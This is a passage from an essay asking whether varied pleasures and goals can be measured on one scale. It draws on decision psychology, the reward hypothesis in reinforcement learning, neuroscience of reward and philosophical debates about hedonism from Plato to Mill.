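Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and deny that a universal scale exists. They think people compare options only with respect to some goal or standard, called a covering value. In their main example, a university has two candidates for a job. One scores 62 for research, based on how often others cite her work, and 4 out of 10 for teaching. The other scores 40 and 7. The university can say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But on Walasek and Brown's view, there is no further scale for weighing the first candidate's 22-point lead in research against the second's 3-point lead in teaching.

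The woman would decide how to spend her evening in the same way. She would choose the concert if she wanted to hear music and the dinner if she wanted company. If she wanted both, she would have to settle on one goal to judge by, or count how many goals each option serves better.

Counting wins can lead in a circle, as Walasek and Brown show with three apartments:

| | Size | Rent | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
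| Apartment 1 | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Apartment 2 | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Apartment 3 | Best | Middle | Worst |

Apartment 1 beats Apartment 2 on location and size, Apartment 2 beats Apartment 3 on location and rent, and Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on rent and size. Someone who always picks the apartment that is better on two of the three attributes will prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Assigning each apartment a fixed value can't reproduce this cycle. Walasek and Brown expect such inconsistencies, which are puzzling if people consult a single scale.

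They admit that it is hard to prove that no universal scale exists, so they argue that many odd findings become less odd without one. For instance, how much people will pay to avoid pain depends heavily on how much money they have available. That example is weak, because a person with more money gives up less by spending some of it, so she could reasonably pay more even if she had a universal scale.

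Easy choices are harder for them to explain. A university that cared about both research and teaching would surely prefer a candidate who scored 61 and 9 on them to one who scored 62 and 4, although each candidate is better on one. Walasek and Brown discuss a similar case from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, in which a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection can have a treatment that raises her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. She would accept it without hesitation, and Baron takes this as a sign that she can weigh the two risks.

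Walasek and Brown reply that rules without any weighing can produce equally systematic choices. A rule that ignores tiny differences would produce them here, but it needs a threshold for what counts as tiny. If that threshold rises when more is at stake on the other side, the rule is hard to tell apart from a trade. Cabanac's volunteers behaved as though they were trading, since they put up with a painful posture for longer as the pay went up.

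### Value while learning and value while choosing

Sripada (2026) gives the most thorough recent defense of a common currency in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. He treats the idea as a claim about mechanisms that could turn out to be false, and he allows for exceptions. One of his arguments is roughly that it's hard to see how else people could choose. If the woman knew of 100 ways to spend an evening and stored a preference for each pair, she would need 4,950 preferences. With a common scale she would need only 100 numbers, and if a restaurant went downhill she could change one number instead of 99 preferences. This is a real advantage, but Hayden and Niv can answer that someone who decides by friends first and price second doesn't have to store preferences for pairs either.

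Sripada replies that value shapes learned habits of action while they are being learned. The actor in the juice example ends up with only tendencies to act, but it got them because rewards raised some tendencies and lowered others. Those rewards were amounts on a single scale, even if they came from different goods. A common currency was therefore present during learning, even though it wasn't needed at the moment of choice.

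He is right about the algorithms, and Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning presupposes rewards that a learner can add together. But engineers designed these algorithms to use a scalar reward, so the algorithms are not evidence that brains use one unless the brain's own reward signal is also a scalar. The dopamine recordings do not settle whether it is.

Another difficulty is that one brain can contain different decision systems. Suppose a planning system rates option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system simply recommends B. The habit system provides no number to compare with 12. Sripada suggests that the brain instead chooses which system to follow, based on how accurate, fast and effortful each has been. He cites experiments in which people relied more on planning when accurate answers earned more, but only if planning made them more accurate. Similarly, he concedes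 that a person using a rule such as the priority heuristic doesn't choose directly by value, but argues that she used value to learn which rule to follow. *Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* takes the opposite view, that a single currency probably doesn't settle disputes between systems, though some of the systems may contain one.

Even if Sripada is right about this, his answer does little to support the argument about pleasure, because a score for how well planning has worked in the past doesn't measure how much pleasure a concert gives.

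His last reply concerns choices that depend on which other options are available. Suppose people split evenly between a concert and a dinner, and are then offered a second concert with slightly better music and slightly less company than the first. In experiments with this structure, the new option takes its share mainly from the option it resembles. The dinner keeps about half the choices and each concert gets about a quarter, so the first concert goes from being as popular as the dinner to half as popular. Walasek and Brown think this is hard to understand if music and company have a fixed rate of exchange.

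Sripada answers with a model in which the woman's attention wanders between the features of the options, and she chooses whichever option first collects enough points. The dinner gains points while she thinks about company, and both concerts gain points while she thinks about music. Because the process is noisy, the two concerts win about equally often. The points are a common scale, and the model predicts the pattern correctly.

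This shows that inconsistent choices are compatible with some kind of common currency. But the points measure how an option compares with its rivals while she is deciding. The first concert gets fewer points when a similar one is on the list, although she would presumably enjoy it just as much. Sripada expects value to have complex links with felt pleasure, but deliberately leaves them out of his defense.

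### Torn between two evenings

Suppose the woman has thought it over and is torn between the concert and the dinner. The concert hall then offers a free drink. She would certainly choose the concert with the drink over the concert without it. But even with the drink, she is still torn between the concert and the dinner.

A precise scale leaves no room for this. On such a scale, one evening must be worth more than the other, or they must be worth exactly the same. If being torn means that they are worth the same, the drink should break the tie:

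- the concert is worth as much as the dinner
- the concert with a drink is worth more than the concert
- so the concert with a drink is worth more than the dinner

Suppose someone thinks neither of two evenings is better than the other. One is then improved slightly, but she still doesn't think it is better than the other. Philosophers call reasoning from such cases the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz took it as a mark of incommensurability when a small improvement doesn't settle the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that two values are incommensurable in this sense if no common measure can capture both.

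The usual reply is that she has a precise scale but reads it badly. Suppose each evening is really worth 50 and the drink adds 1, but her judgment of the difference is typically off by about 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, she would choose the concert 50 percent of the time without the drink and 54 percent of the time with it. She could easily feel as torn as before. A backstage pass worth 10 would raise the figure to 84 percent, and she would probably notice that.

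With errors of that size, she should prefer the concert with a drink to the same concert without one only 54 percent of the time, so the reply has to explain why she is so sure that the drink improves the concert. Most of her errors probably cancel out when she compares the concert with itself. If she misjudges how good the band will be, she misjudges it equally in both cases, which leaves the drink as the only difference. This fits the model with wandering attention, in which people compare options one feature at a time.

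A noisy scale can still explain the case, but an imprecise one explains it equally well. Suppose the concert offers 10 units of music and the dinner 10 units of company, and her preferences determine only that a unit of company is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 units of music. The dinner is then worth anywhere from 8 to 12 units of music. Adding a drink brings the concert up to 10.5, which is still inside that range, so she stays torn. She would prefer a concert worth 13, because that is above the range.

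Counting her choices may not distinguish the two. If her preferences were imprecise and she settled on some rate within the range each time she had to decide, a small improvement would also make her choose the concert slightly more often. The effect could also be small, and a researcher would need thousands of choices to reliably detect a rise from 50 to 54 percent.

Experience might be more informative. If she is torn because she doesn't know how much she will enjoy each evening, going to dozens of concerts and dinners should make it easier to decide. If she is still torn after that, her indecision is better evidence for imprecision, though comparing the two could also be noisy, and experience might not reduce that noise.

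### A pattern in choices or a quantity in the chooser

Dennett (2019), replying to Spurrett, says that whether people need a common currency to represent all their preferences depends on what the terms mean. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, separates two easily confused meanings. An "ultimate" currency is a pattern in behavior that exists if some ranking of the options fits what the chooser does. A "proximal" currency is a quantity inside the chooser that helps to produce the choice. A typical chess program has a proximal currency because it scores each position and uses the scores to pick its move.

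An animal can behave as if it compared options on a common scale without actually comparing them. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they run into, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them. A hormone released during egg laying stops their mouths from moving, so they aren't weighing their offspring against a meal, even though an observer could describe them as ranking one above the other.

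If people trade concerts against dinners consistently enough, a single ranking will describe the pattern of their choices. Representation theorems specify how consistent the choices must be. Showing that the ranking reflects a quantity in the chooser takes further evidence. An animal with one body only has to select one option, and it can do that without a common scale, as the sea slug does with its one mouth. This weakens a common argument for such a quantity, which is that the woman can't be in two places at once, so her brain must bring all the competing options together before she acts.

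Experiments by Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover offer better evidence. Rats chose between tasty solutions and electrical brain stimulation, and they valued the two together at roughly the sum of their separate values. Rats that compared options one feature at a time would not be expected to add values this way, so it is reasonable to infer that they measured these two rewards on a common scale. Hayden and Niv want to see the same kind of adding in neurons, but these experiments show it only in behavior.

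That still leaves the question of what the quantity is. Carruthers, who regards valence as a natural kind, reports growing support for the idea that it is the common currency of all intuitive decisions, in humans and other animals. Spurrett is more doubtful that pleasure can be the common currency. He mentions mountaineers, who go to great lengths to do something that hurts, and points out that most neuroscientists who separate wanting from liking think only wanting could explain behavior as a whole. Carruthers could answer that a climber who has planned an expedition for a year isn't deciding intuitively. That answer is harder to apply to the man with his phone at two in the morning, who starts another round without thinking. A scale based on his choices would rank the next round above sleep and above many things he enjoys more.

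## When several rewards can be written as one number

One number for each evening might describe what the woman wants even if her brain contains no such number. Reinforcement learning relies on a general version of this idea, the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single scalar reward. If that is true of fun, a designer could combine challenge, company and thrill into one reward, and a learner that maximized its total would pursue what the woman wants.

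If a point of company is always worth two points of challenge to her, her reward can be written as one number, challenge + 2 × company. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that learning from several rewards with fixed weights is equivalent to standard learning from their weighted sum. Combining the rewards becomes harder when the weights change, or when she wants something other than a weighted sum.

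### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything the learner observes and does, in order. The preferences also cover gambles, such as a coin toss between two histories. A single reward can represent them if and only if they meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

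- Completeness: given any two evenings, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. She is never simply unable to compare them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers the roller coaster to the puzzle and the puzzle to the jokes, she prefers the coaster to the jokes.
- Independence: if she prefers a concert to a dinner, she also prefers "concert on heads, film on tails" to "dinner on heads, film on tails", however someone has weighted the coin.
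- Continuity: suppose she prefers the coaster to the puzzle, and the puzzle to a night of food poisoning. Then some gamble between the coaster and food poisoning is exactly as good to her as the puzzle, perhaps one with a 1 percent chance of food poisoning.

These four conditions guarantee that every complete history can be given a number, and that a gamble's number is the average of the numbers for its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. These numbers give more information than a ranking. Suppose she is indifferent between the puzzle and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of the coaster and a 60 percent chance of the jokes. The puzzle's number must then lie 40 percent of the way from the jokes' number to the coaster's. The jokes, puzzle and coaster could get 0, 40 and 100, or 10, 14 and 20, but not 1, 2 and 3.

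These numbers also depend on how people feel about risk, so they aren't simply the amounts of pleasure that a hedonist needs. Someone who hates gambling might give up the puzzle only for a 70 percent chance of the coaster. He would then give the puzzle 70, even if he enjoys it no more than someone who gives it 40.

The fifth condition concerns time. A learner receives its reward step by step, so the number for a whole history has to break up into numbers for single events. Bowling and colleagues call the condition temporal γ-indifference, and it guarantees that

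u(event, then the rest) = r(event) + γ(event) × u(rest)

Here u is the worth of a history, r is the reward for its first event, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can differ from one event to another. An event can therefore shrink the difference in worth between two ways of continuing, but it can't reverse her preference between them. Suppose the coaster is worth 8 to her and the jokes 6, but after a huge meal she would rather have the jokes. The meal adds the same reward whichever comes next and multiplies the coaster's lead of 2 by γ. Since γ can't be negative, the jokes can't be worth more than the coaster after the meal, so no reward of this kind fits her preferences.

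A Markov reward depends only on the learner's current state and action, not on how she got there. Past events can still affect the reward if the state records what matters about them. For example, if the state includes how full she is, riding on a full stomach and riding on an empty one can have different rewards.

### What the numbers mean

The theorem shows when a number can represent a chooser's preferences, but it doesn't show that the chooser has such a number inside it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words of a language. On this account, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two sets of rewards mean the same thing if they produce the same order of preference.

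They give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours. To stay motivated, she rewards herself whenever she runs faster than the day before. If that is all she does, her best plan is to keep slowing down and speeding up again. If she also penalizes herself by the right amount for slowing down, the best way to train is the same as without the daily rewards.

If fun is a reward, it is mathematically possible for two people to behave identically even though one has a little fun with every step of a puzzle and the other has none until the puzzle is finished. Even a complete record of what someone does may therefore not reveal when she was having fun.

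### A coin toss that beats both evenings

Some goals can't be written as an expected scalar reward. Suppose the woman scores her evenings for challenge and company, and wants to make the smaller of her two expected scores as large as possible. Evening A is all puzzles, with 10 for challenge and 0 for company, while evening B is all jokes, with 0 for challenge and 10 for company. The smaller score is 0 for either evening. If she tosses a coin to choose between them, she can expect 5 for challenge and 5 for company, so the smaller score is 5 and the coin toss meets her goal better than either evening does.

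No scalar reward can reproduce her preference for the coin toss over both A and B. If A has reward a and B has reward b, the toss has an expected reward of (a + b)/2, which can't be greater than both. With rewards of 6 for A and 8 for B, for example, the toss gets 7, which is less than B's 8. Her goal violates independence. She is indifferent between A and B, so if a coin has A on both sides, replacing one A with B should make no difference, but it raises the score from 0 to 5.

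This is an odd choice for someone who wants balance, because however the coin lands, her evening will lack either company or challenge. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, explain when to judge by average scores and when to judge each outcome separately. A company that edits large numbers of videos every day cares about its average speed and power use, while a patient who will have a treatment only once cares about how good her own outcome is likely to be.

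The difference shows up if the woman has a third option, evening C, a pub quiz with friends that scores (4, 4):

| Plan | Smaller of the two expected scores | Expected value of the evening's smaller score |
|---|---|---|
| A: puzzles | 0 | 0 |
| B: jokes | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 | 0 |
| C: pub quiz | 4 | 4 |

If she wants balance within each evening, she should go to the quiz. No weighted sum of challenge and company ranks it first. With equal weights, A and B each score 10 and the quiz scores 8, and unequal weights put either A or B further ahead. But the numbers in the last column are still valid scalar values for whole evenings.

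To turn them into rewards for single steps, the learner needs a record of the evening so far. Suppose an evening has four hours, and each hour of puzzles adds 5 points of challenge while each hour of jokes adds 5 points of company. The reward for each hour is the increase in the smaller total:

| Hour | Activity | Challenge so far | Company so far | Smaller total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
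| 1 | Puzzles | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Puzzles | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Jokes | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Jokes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Without discounting, the rewards add up to 10, the smaller total at the end of the evening. Four hours of puzzles alone would have earned nothing. The learner has to remember only which total is ahead and by how much, not everything that happened. Its reward is a single number, but it can calculate that number only because it tracks challenge and company separately.

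A record also helps if she wants balance over a longer period. Over ten evenings, alternating between A and B gives her 50 points of each, whereas ten coin tosses could easily give her 70 and 30. The only goal a record can't help with is one about the chances themselves. Such a goal can be reasonable when people have to share. If she has one spare ticket for the roller coaster and two friends who want it, she may prefer tossing a coin to simply giving it to either of them, because a toss gives both a fair chance. It is hard to think of a similar reason for her own fun.

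### Three classes of goals

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three classes of goals that scalar Markov rewards mostly cannot express. They count a reward as expressing a goal only if it ranks all policies, or rules for acting, in the same order as the goal does. Agreeing on the best policy isn't enough, because a learner rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment.

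The first class of goals combines several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a scalar Markov reward can express such a goal only if it amounts to maximizing a fixed weighted sum of those rewards. This rules out maximizing the smaller of two expected scores. Apart from trivial cases, it also rules out giving one good strict priority over another, maximizing the number of goods that reach a set level, and maximizing one good provided another reaches a set level.

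The second class involves risk. Many people would prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this caution with a curve that gets flatter as the total grows, such as the square root. The certain 5 is then worth about 2.2, and the gamble about 1.7. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a curve applied to another reward's total across all possible histories. The problem resembles the one with balance because the worth of another point depends on how many points she already has.

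Goals in the third class, which they call modal, depend on what the learner could do as well as on what it does. Their example is the instruction to always be able to return to the start. Some fun seems to work this way. A party can be fun partly because the guests are free to leave, and locking the doors would make it less fun even for a guest who planned to stay. This fits Oh and Pham's view that fun involves a sense of liberation. For any one known environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward that captures the goal, for instance by listing the places from which a guest can get out. But no single reward works in every environment, unless the goal didn't actually depend on what the learner could do.

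These results weaken the reward hypothesis less than they seem to, because Skalse and Abate don't let the designer add anything to the learner's states. If the state includes running totals, a scalar reward can express caution about an evening's total or a wish for balance within the evening. Similarly, if a guest can see whether the doors are locked, her current state already includes the relevant fact.

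### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that intelligence and its abilities can all arise from maximizing reward. For example, a squirrel that only wants to be less hungry has to recognize good nuts, remember where it hid them, and mislead other squirrels about the location. Sutton and his coauthors distinguish this claim about how abilities develop from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent every goal. Only the reward hypothesis bears directly on whether fun fits on a single scale, but they also state that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

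In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that weighted sums miss some good compromises, as they missed the pub quiz, and that no scalar can represent strict priorities. They also note that animals have many drives, including hunger, thirst and the need for company, whose relative weights vary with the circumstances. Even if the brain has a common currency, they think this variation limits how far a single objective can explain behavior. They also consider it dangerous to build a very capable system that maximizes one reward without limit.

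Their objection to weighted sums is correct, but it doesn't apply to every scalar reward, since an agent rewarded for balance would also choose the quiz. Changes in the relative weights of drives don't rule out a single reward either. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) criticize the reward hypothesis in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, but they accept that having many drives doesn't refute it. A designer can add the drives together and include anything that changes their weights, such as hunger, in the state.

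Vamplew and colleagues have a better argument about learning. A learner that sees only a total can't easily adjust when its goals change, but one that learns about each good separately can adjust almost immediately, like the mouse that stored separate values for food and water. This is a good reason to give a learner several rewards, but a single reward could still perfectly describe what the mouse wants, even if it is hard to learn from.

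Hamidi and Deacon's own objection is that many drives set limits to stay within rather than amounts to maximize. An animal might try to gather as much food as possible while keeping its risk within a "survival budget". Its best policy might then be to forage half the time, chosen at random, whereas with a scalar reward there is always a best policy without randomness. But randomness helps here only because the limit applies to average risk. An animal dies from what actually happens to it, and a scalar reward can account for this by giving death a very low value. Similarly, a person who needs some company every week cares about how much she actually gets.

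They also argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms as different as grass and grasshoppers, which can't be ranked on one scale. That may be so, but evolution doesn't make choices based on preferences, so the example is little help in understanding how someone decides to spend an evening.

### Which failures matter for fun

People who enjoy themselves probably break the continuity condition less often than their words suggest. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that if a person's preferences break this condition but meet the others, the reward may have to be a list of numbers in order of priority, where a later number matters only if the earlier ones are tied. The paper describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. A woman who regarded death this way could never drive to the fair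 if staying at home were even slightly safer. Someone who does drive there accepts a tiny risk for an evening of fun, even if she sincerely says that safety comes first.

A wish for variety is much more common. Suppose she would be happy with puzzles on Friday and jokes on Saturday, or the other way around, but not with the same thing on both nights. If each night's activity has a fixed reward, the two varied weekends together earn as much as the two repetitive ones, because each pair includes puzzles once and jokes once on each night. So the varied weekends can't both earn more than the repetitive ones. The learner can solve this by remembering on Saturday what it did on Friday. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) contains a counterexample of the same form as the weekend one, which Bowling and colleagues discuss, and an efficient way to check whether a Markov reward can express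 a given task.

Other needs take longer to show up. Mertens and colleagues imagine three workers who rotate among three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A large dose in one day, a high total over a month, or years of low exposure can each harm a worker. In their simulated example, the best schedule depended on which of these harms the planner considered, and considering all three led to a different one again. Fun can also go wrong over different lengths of time. Too many loops in ten minutes make a rider sick, an evening can be one-sided, and months without friends can leave someone lonely even if every evening was fun.

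In principle, one reward could cover all of this, since Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the entire history. But a learner with limited memory may be unable to calculate such a reward, and the hypothesis becomes much less informative, because a history already includes everything that might matter. It is more useful to ask how short a record would be enough. For balance within an evening, the difference between two totals was enough. Abel and Ho mention 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that uses a similar record to keep a total within a chosen range, which would suit someone who wants an evening to be exciting but not too exciting. It is much less clear how short a record could capture what months of friendship add to an evening.

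People's actual choices also violate independence, as the economist Maurice Allais showed. Suppose someone prefers a certain dinner to an 80 percent chance of a wonderful concert. If both chances are divided by four, she must choose between a 25 percent chance of the dinner and a 20 percent chance of the concert. Many people switch to the concert in cases like this, although independence requires them to stay with the dinner. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence that people's behavior can depart from their goals. Another possible reply is that missing the concert after giving up a certain dinner is especially disappointing, and that this disappointment is part of the outcome. The second reply is plausible for fun, because disappointment can spoil an evening. But if a defender of independence could add a feeling to the outcome whenever someone violated it, no choice would count as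 a violation.

Completeness is the condition most likely to cause problems. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. They quote the philosopher Ruth Chang, who says that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. They point out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward assumes that any two outcomes can be compared.

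A better memory doesn't solve this problem. The woman torn between a concert and a dinner might remember every evening of her life and still be unable to decide. If her preferences really are imprecise, and she isn't just misreading a precise scale, no single number represents them. Bowling and colleagues note that some versions of the theory drop completeness, an approach that goes back to the economist Robert Aumann.

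A range of scalar rewards can represent her preferences, with one reward for each rate of exchange between music and company that those preferences allow. She prefers one evening to another only if it has the higher reward at every rate. A designer who picked one rate from the range would be making choices she has not made.

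## Whether a single reward signal would make pleasure the only human value

Suppose the open questions about the brain all came out in favor of unity, and a single scalar reward turned out to train every person. It would be tempting to conclude that puzzles, jokes and roller coasters are just ways of getting more of it. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A single reward signal trains people.
2. Anything that a reward signal trains ultimately wants that signal.
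3. The signal is pleasure.
4. So people ultimately want only pleasure.

The conclusion that people are motivated only by pleasure is called motivational hedonism. It leaves open what is good, since someone could want only pleasure and be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another argument for it, that people try to get as much value for themselves as they can and believe this value is pleasure, but calls both premises questionable. The argument from reward is interesting partly because it doesn't rely on either premise.

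The argument's third step is doubtful, because liking and learning seem to depend on partly separate processes in the brain. The second step also has a gap, even if the third is true.

### What reward trains a learner to want

Suppose a simple learner has solved hundreds of puzzles and values the next one at 8. It has never taken a certain pill that would give it a reward of 50, so its stored value for the pill is 0 and it chooses the puzzle. Reward has shaped its preferences, but it now pursues the puzzle even when far more reward is available.

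Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a learner that aims at reward would reliably choose, for example, reward without eating a pizza over eating the pizza without reward. The puzzle solver fails this test at first. But if it happens to take the pill, a learning rate of one tenth raises the pill's value to 5, and a second dose raises it to 9.5, above the puzzle's value. Turner also limits his argument to learning methods that adjust a learner's tendencies to act without giving it a model of the world. People can plan, so someone who hears about the pill can work out what it would do before trying it, and some people take drugs for that reason.

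Others say they would refuse. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, recalls a conversation in which the futurist Greg Stock predicted that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that the pills might be more fun than real science, but said he would make sure never to take them. Nobody has offered him one, and he might change his mind after two doses, as the simple learner did. But his refusal is easier to explain if he wants to discover things than if he wants only the feeling.

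The second step would also imply that people want only to reproduce, since natural selection shaped human desires by favoring whatever helped people reproduce. Yet people use birth control and enjoy sex anyway. The parallel is loose, because selection works over generations and reward within one person's life. Still, it shows that a process can shape people's desires without becoming what they desire.

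Inferring people's values from a reward function is also risky because reward functions often mix things people want as ends with things they want only as means, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. For example, a father might give his daughter a gold star for practicing scales because he wants her to enjoy playing the piano. Someone who inferred his values from the stars would wrongly conclude that he valued practicing scales for its own sake.

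### Pleasure that decides without being the goal

Carruthers accepts much more of the hedonist's argument. In *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024), a short summary of his book, he says there are very good grounds for thinking that pleasure and displeasure are the common currency of all decisions, such as whether honey is worth the bee stings. This seems to make altruism impossible. If every choice depends on anticipated pleasure, a woman who saves a stranger's life must do it to feel good, or to avoid feeling bad about doing nothing.

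In reply, *Pleasure and Desire* (Carruthers, 2025) describes how a person anticipates an option. When she imagines it, networks in her brain respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and that feeling becomes part of how she represents the option. If she is considering a rescue, the pleasure that determines her choice is one she feels now, while imagining the rescue, and it makes the rescue itself look worth doing. She doesn't need to think about how she will feel afterwards. Similarly, a driver steers by what she sees without driving in order to have visual experiences.

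This works only if pleasure represents other things as good. The philosophers Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward think that a pleasant experience contains a command, "more of me!", where "me" is the experience itself. Carruthers points out that if all decisions were based on such commands, people would always be choosing experiences for themselves, which would be a form of motivational hedonism. He replies that pleasure also carries information about what is good for survival and reproduction, which explains why the brain uses it in decisions and learning. But one state could both carry information and give a command, so this reply alone doesn't rule out the hedonist's reading.

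Cases where a person's feelings don't match the facts are more helpful. Suppose the woman can choose between two dinners. At one, her friends find her jokes very funny, but she goes home wrongly believing that they were bored. At the other, they are bored but pretend so well that she never finds out. If she wanted only her own future pleasure, she should choose the second, but many people would at least hesitate.

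A hedonist can answer that the thought of being fooled is unpleasant to her now. Carruthers would agree, because on his account a present feeling about the option decides the choice. But she would then be giving up future pleasure to have friends who really laugh. The hedonist might say that she only wants to get rid of the unpleasant thought, but then a pill that made her forget the deception should satisfy her. Yudkowsky considers a similar offer, a simulated world with a pill to forget that it is simulated, and turns it down.

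Carruthers's theory is awkward to apply to altruism. If pleasure represents what helps a person's genes survive, then a woman drawn to rescue a stranger at great risk to herself may be wrongly representing the rescue as good for her genes. Carruthers can say that she doesn't think about genes and that the rescue simply strikes her as worth doing. Her motive would still be altruistic, though it would depend on a kind of error.

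### Many drives, one learning signal

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed an explanation of where these feelings come from, and an essay in the magazine Asterisk presents it for non-specialists. He divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows mostly fixed rules that evolved long ago. It supplies rewards for many things, including food, warmth, play, exploration and social bonding.

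Fixed rules can't refer to puns or roller coasters, because a brain has to learn what those are. Byrnes thinks circuits he calls Thought Assessors solve this problem. Each one learns to predict something the steering subsystem is about to do, such as produce goosebumps or tears. Once a circuit has learned which thoughts come before tears, a thought alone can help set them off. There may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits, and one predicts a thought's overall valence, roughly how rewarding it is.

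His best-developed example is laughter. He suggests that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when there are mild signs of danger but no other reason to think the animal is in serious trouble, as when a baby is tickled. As the child grows up, she learns to recognize more abstract threats, such as an awkward remark between friends, and laughs at those too. The same rule fits riding a roller coaster very well, but not solving a logic puzzle alone, where the fun would have to come from something like a drive to explore. Fun would then have several sources, all of which could raise the same overall valence.

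Songbirds show that a brain can base reward on something as abstract as a remembered tune. When a young bird practices, its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to its tutor's song than before. But the Asterisk essay also describes evidence that fits several training signals better than one. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different parts of the fly's learning center. Even on Byrnes's theory, the circuit that predicts tears learns from tears, not pleasure, so the first step of the argument would be only partly true. The essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

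Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, support a similar division with maps of the cell types in the mouse brain. The cortex has far more neurons than the hypothalamus and brainstem, but those deeper regions have many more cell types. They explain this by treating the steering subsystem as a high-dimensional reward function, one that responds to a huge range of things. They count compassion, social bonding and curiosity as innate drives, and think the steering subsystem translates all its drives into a currency of "pleasure, pain and drive".

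The variety of cells is good evidence for many separate circuits, but weaker evidence for many values, since swallowing needs specialized circuits too. It also can't show that the drives are combined into one number, because "pleasure, pain and drive" could be three numbers.

Even if different pleasures end up as one number, people can still want the things that produce it. Suppose comforting a friend and solving a puzzle each give a woman 5 units of reward. She learns to want her friend to feel better and to want to solve puzzles. The equal rewards might explain why she finds it hard to choose between the two, but they don't turn either desire into a desire for 5 units of reward.

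### Plato, Bentham and Mill

The dispute about whether varied pleasures amount to one good is much older than the theory of reward. In Plato's dialogue *Philebus*, Protarchus defends the view that pleasure is the good, and Socrates objects that pleasures differ greatly from one another. For example, a dissolute man enjoys himself, while a temperate man enjoys being temperate. Protarchus answers that these pleasures come from opposite things but are not opposites. Socrates then compares pleasure to color, which people see only as particular colors.

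Carpenter, in *Pleasure as Complex, Pleasure as Temptress*, argues that this variety doesn't refute hedonism. A person can consistently aim at something that takes many forms, and Socrates admits that knowledge, which he prefers to pleasure, takes many forms too. Variety is a bigger problem for measuring pleasure. Every pleasure may have a duration and an intensity, but so do perceptions in general, and nobody thinks a perception is more valuable because it is bigger.

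In 1789 Jeremy Bentham proposed measuring pleasures by their intensity, duration, certainty and a few other features. He later wrote that push-pin, a children's game, is more valuable than music or poetry if it gives more pleasure. John Stuart Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures also differ in quality. He considered one pleasure higher than another if people who know both wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other "which their nature is capable of". That limit makes his view easier to fit on a single scale than it first seems. If a person can get at most 100 units of pleasure from push-pin in a lifetime, poetry worth 1,000 would count as the higher pleasure.

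Finding a single reward signal in the brain wouldn't settle the disagreement between Bentham and Mill. The size of a reward determines how much it changes a learner's behavior, and a phone game may change it more than a poem does without being better for anyone. Mill also saw that a means can become an end, as when some people who first wanted money for what it buys come to want it for itself. He counted the money as part of such a person's happiness, which let him remain a hedonist, but the miser still wants the money itself.

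Hedonism was especially prominent in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but philosophers and scientists widely rejected it in the twentieth.

### One perfect evening forever

Yudkowsky approached the question by asking what people would want if they could have anything. He wrote a series of essays, mostly in December 2008 and January 2009, on what he called fun theory. According to the overview page *Fun Theory*, it concerns how much fun there could be in the universe and whether people would ever run out of it. Its central claim is that human values are complex, in that a good life has many ingredients, including love, beauty, learning and challenge, and maximizing any one of them would mean losing the others.

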